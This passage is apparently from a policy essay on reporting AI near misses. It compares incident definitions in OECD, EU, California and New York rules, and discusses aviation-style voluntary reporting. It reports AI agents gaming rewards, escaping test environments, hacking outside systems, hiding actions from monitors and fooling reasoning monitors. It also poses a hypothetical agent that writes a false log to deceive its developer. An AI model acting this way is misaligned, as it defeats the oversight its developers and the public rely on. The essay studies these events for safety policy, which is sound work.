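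The better counterexamples came before any known harm to outsiders. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems. The same programme also partly supports Rehberger, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. OpenAI's pause in September also followed a contained event, but it came two months after the Hugging Face incident. That recent disaster may have made it easier for staff and the public to see the new escape as a close call.

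Rehberger's critics can fairly reply that harmless experience can be evidence of safety. An AI assistant that has processed 3,000 documents without harm is probably safer than one that failed on the tenth. By the rule of three, the first assistant's failure rate per document is likely below 0.1%, provided that future documents resemble the earlier ones.

That condition is hard to meet when someone is trying to cause the failure. If only 6 of the 3,000 documents contained an attack, the record provides almost no evidence of how well the assistant resists attacks. A system that gives in to one attack in five would still have a 26% chance of resisting all six. Its risk would be about 0.04% per document at first, but would rise to 1% if attackers noticed the opportunity and put hidden instructions in 5% of documents. The risk would rise even though the system was no weaker, and nobody could have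 foreseen the rise from the earlier calculation.

OpenAI makes a stronger case for learning from experience when it argues that gradual deployment let it find and close gaps before giving more people access. This argument rests on faults the company looked for and fixed, rather than on an absence of bad news. Its experiments with agents trying to escape are better evidence, since each attempt tests the barriers directly. Agents did get out, and OpenAI claims only that it found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

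The value of a clean record also depends on whether anyone would have noticed a failure. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

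## Whether harmless AI events have to be reported

Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from organisations that chose to describe them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If an actual intrusion fell below the threshold, most near misses probably will too.

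A law that requires companies to report only events that caused harm has the same outcome bias as individuals. If two companies run the same careless test and, by bad luck, one of the tests causes harm, the regulator will hear only from that company.

A law that requires companies to report only harmful events leaves the regulator with very little data. Suppose AI agents send malicious code to 40 software projects a year, and reviewers catch it 95% of the time. The regulator can expect two reports of harm a year. If a new generation of models doubles the attempts to 80, the regulator can expect four. But even without that increase, four or more reports would occur in about one year in seven. If companies had to report every attempt, the regulator would see a rise from 40 to 80, which is too large to attribute to chance.

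Legislators still have reasons to require reports only when harm has occurred. A death or a wiped database is much easier to recognise than an event that could have caused one, and a company can't easily dispute that the harm happened.

### "Leads to" and "could lead to"

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has separate terms for harm and the possibility of harm. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". These definitions do not oblige anyone to report anything.

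The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires serious incidents to be reported. It defines a "serious incident" as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" results such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to serious harm, but legislators left those words out of the final Act.

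Under the EU AI Act, companies report serious incidents to national regulators, as Wei and Heim (2025) explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They consider the definition of "serious incident" somewhat ambiguous. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and general-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Code's reporting deadlines depend on the severity of the incident.

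California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". The California State Assembly's analysis puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
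- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The fourth kind of reportable event can be harmless. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* overlooks this kind when it says that companies have to report only physical harm.

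New York first passed a broader rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted some harmless events as a "safety incident" if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These events included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

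The governor then negotiated changes with lawmakers. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that definition with one that has the same four parts as California's. The maximum penalty for a first violation also fell from $10 million to $1 million. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the Act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

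Both the EU and New York therefore considered a definition that would have covered many near misses, and then adopted a narrower one.

### One rejected piece of code

Suppose a company is testing how well its new model can hack. The agent is supposed to attack a practice target, but it finds a way onto the live internet and submits code to a real software project. The code would steal passwords from anyone who installed it. A volunteer who maintains the project thinks it looks odd and rejects it. (The AI Security Institute's test in July included a similar attempt.)

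The event fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, since stolen passwords could plausibly lead to harm. A very strict reading might exclude it, because code that someone has already rejected can no longer lead to harm. Either way, the company has no duty to tell anyone about it.

Under the EU's final definition, the company has to report the event only if it directly or indirectly led to one of the listed harms. A lawyer might find such a harm if the agent had also collected personal data on its way to the project, because that could breach fundamental rights.

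Three of California's four kinds of reportable incident require harm, so they don't cover a harmless event. The fourth depends on whom the agent deceived. New York's amended Act has the same test. It specifies deception "against the frontier developer", so tricking the volunteer is not enough to require a report.

Suppose the agent also wrote a false log entry to hide the submission from the company. That is deception of the developer, but two further conditions apply. First, the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This condition is probably met because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not lying to the company, though the company could argue that any hacking test invites an agent to evade monitoring. Second, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgment first, and it may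 not see one false log entry and a rejected password stealer as a step towards 50 deaths.

If the company decides that the event qualifies, it must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From January, it will also have to tell a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours.

| Rule | Deciding words | Position in November 2026 | Must the company report the code? |
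|---|---|---|---|
| OECD hazard | "could plausibly lead to" | Definition only | No |
| EU, 2021 proposal | "might have led" | Replaced | Possibly, if the Act covered the system |
| EU AI Act | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Law, applying in stages | No, without a listed harm |
| California SB 53 | Harm, or deception of the developer | In force | Only if the agent also deceived the company in a way that qualifies |
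| New York, as first passed | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | Repealed | Probably, within 72 hours |
| New York, as amended | Harm, or deception "against the frontier developer" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California |

Under New York's first version, the company would probably have to report the event, but it could deny that the event was evidence of a risk on the scale of 100 deaths. It would have a better case if the software project had a dozen users than if banks relied on it.

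The result might also have been different if a government institute had run the test, because the agent would then have been evading the institute's monitoring, and the fourth part of the definition concerns the controls "of its frontier developer". A model that fooled an outside tester might not trigger the rule, even though the danger would be the same.

The volunteer could report the event himself, but he probably wouldn't know that an AI had sent the code. California's reporting system is open to the public, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, and New York's will be too. New York's office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public.

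Both states also receive confidential summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In New York, these are due every three months unless the company and the office agree on another schedule. A summary could include a near miss if the company counts testing as internal use and considers the event important enough to change its assessment.

### Pressure to widen the rules

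In August, OpenAI called for California to amend its law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would cover near misses. The password stealer would probably qualify, if the volunteer's review counts as a security control, but code that wiped people's disks might not, because it would not expose anything confidential. The proposal, as Engadget quotes it, also calls for companies to monitor models, not to report what they find.

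The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California still needs to do.

Six days later, the state sued OpenAI. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. It is unclear how many of these incidents were near misses, since an agent can escape its controls without coming close to harming anyone. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. If so, that is a reason to collect such reports from all of them.

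California sued OpenAI under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state also drew on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. It may be right to do this, but other companies could conclude that disclosing less is safer.

### How aviation protects people who report

American aviation deals with this problem by separating mandatory reports from voluntary ones. Airlines must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about certain accidents and collisions. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, technicians and others can file voluntary reports about less serious events, and many of these reports go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

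NASA runs that system on the FAA's behalf. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, it cannot fine the people who write to it. It removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. Under FAA policy, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident can usually avoid a fine or suspension if she files a report within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

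Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. They credit its success to legal protections and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. But Tamuz's example of the Boeing 757s shows that reports don't guarantee a response.

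The system has also proved hard to copy. American railways have a similar one, which NASA runs too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral operator is evidently not enough to attract companies that see little benefit in taking part.

### Copying the system for AI

Kris Shrishak (2023), a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued for near-miss reporting in AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, which mostly cover harm that has already happened. Shrishak wants developers, designers and companies that use AI to have incentives to share near misses, including how they prevented a serious incident. He proposes aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach as a guide.

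Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They define near misses broadly, as events that could have caused harm but did not, so the definition includes cases in which a safeguard worked. In one hospital study they cite, about 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI is similar, a rule that required reports only of major harm would leave out nearly all incidents.

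They also warn against using one system for both learning and punishment. People who expect a fine will not volunteer information, and a regulator that promises never to punish cannot hold a careless company to account. Most industries therefore run separate systems. For AI, that could mean mandatory reports of serious harm to a regulator and voluntary reports of near misses to a body without enforcement powers. Bills in Congress have proposed a voluntary system within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not police companies.

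Wei and Heim are not sure that aviation is the right model. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. The protection for people who report would also have to be different, because engineers at AI companies don't have a licence to lose, as pilots do, and are more likely to worry about their jobs.

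Voluntary reports would also tend to come from companies that already stress safety, since NASA's engineers reported more near misses when their leaders stressed it. A company with a poor safety climate could join the system and report almost nothing. This is a good reason to make at least some near-miss reports mandatory.

### Too many reports and no agreed list

A reporting system that accepts every odd event can easily be overwhelmed. Companies run AI agents far more often than airlines fly planes, and one wrong setting can produce the same fault thousands of times. The best solution is to count causes instead of runs, as Anthropic did when it grouped its six runs into three incidents. Aviation's system has handled about 40,000 reports a year on average, so a large number of reports is not in itself a reason to give up on collecting them.

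It is harder to decide which harmless events must be reported in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear engineers can treat a failed pump as a precursor because they know roughly what else would have to fail before the core melted. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI failures lead to accidents, and a vague reporting rule is easy to evade. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded to unclear reporting requirements by denying that defects were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the defects it had disputed.

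A rule could list a few observable acts that companies must report, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, acting on a system outside its task or disabling a monitor. Companies would then only have to establish whether the agent had done one of these things, without estimating the chance of 50 deaths. The list could still have gaps, as some American states' data breach laws did. Those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed the gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. A list for AI would also need regular revision, and voluntary reports could help identify what it missed.

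### Secrecy and reassurance

Companies may object that reports would reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to exploit a weakness. California and New York already exempt incident reports from public records requests. Trade secrets may also be removed from California's reports before legislators see them (CalMatters, 2025). These protections answer the objection, but they can stop other developers from learning anything from the reports. California will publish its first summary in 2027, and New York will publish its first in 2028, with only "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents.

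Aviation publishes near-miss reports without names, which works well when there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. This would work less well for AI, because if only five companies have models capable of an attack, readers will often guess which one wrote the report. The body receiving the reports could delay publication until the company had fixed the weakness, and could describe the fault without describing the model, but it could not promise the anonymity that a pilot gets.

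The research on near misses suggests that hundreds of reports of harmless events could also persuade officials that AI is safe, a problem that proposals for AI reporting tend to overlook. A summary such as "80 losses of control, no injuries" describes the events as disasters that did not occur, and descriptions of this kind made people less cautious in the hurricane experiments.

That is a reason for officials to present the reports carefully, but not to stop collecting them. The same summary could state what prevented harm in each case. Suppose a designed safeguard stopped 60 of the agents, alert strangers stopped 15, and the other five did no damage for reasons nobody can explain. The total is still 80 events without an injury, but readers can now see that 20 of them depended on something other than the company's own precautions. Removing all detail to protect companies would also remove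 this information, so New York's office will have to decide how much it can aggregate the reports without hiding the role of luck.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a summary like this would keep officials alert. A cheap experiment could give each official one of the two versions at random and ask how many inspections they would order.
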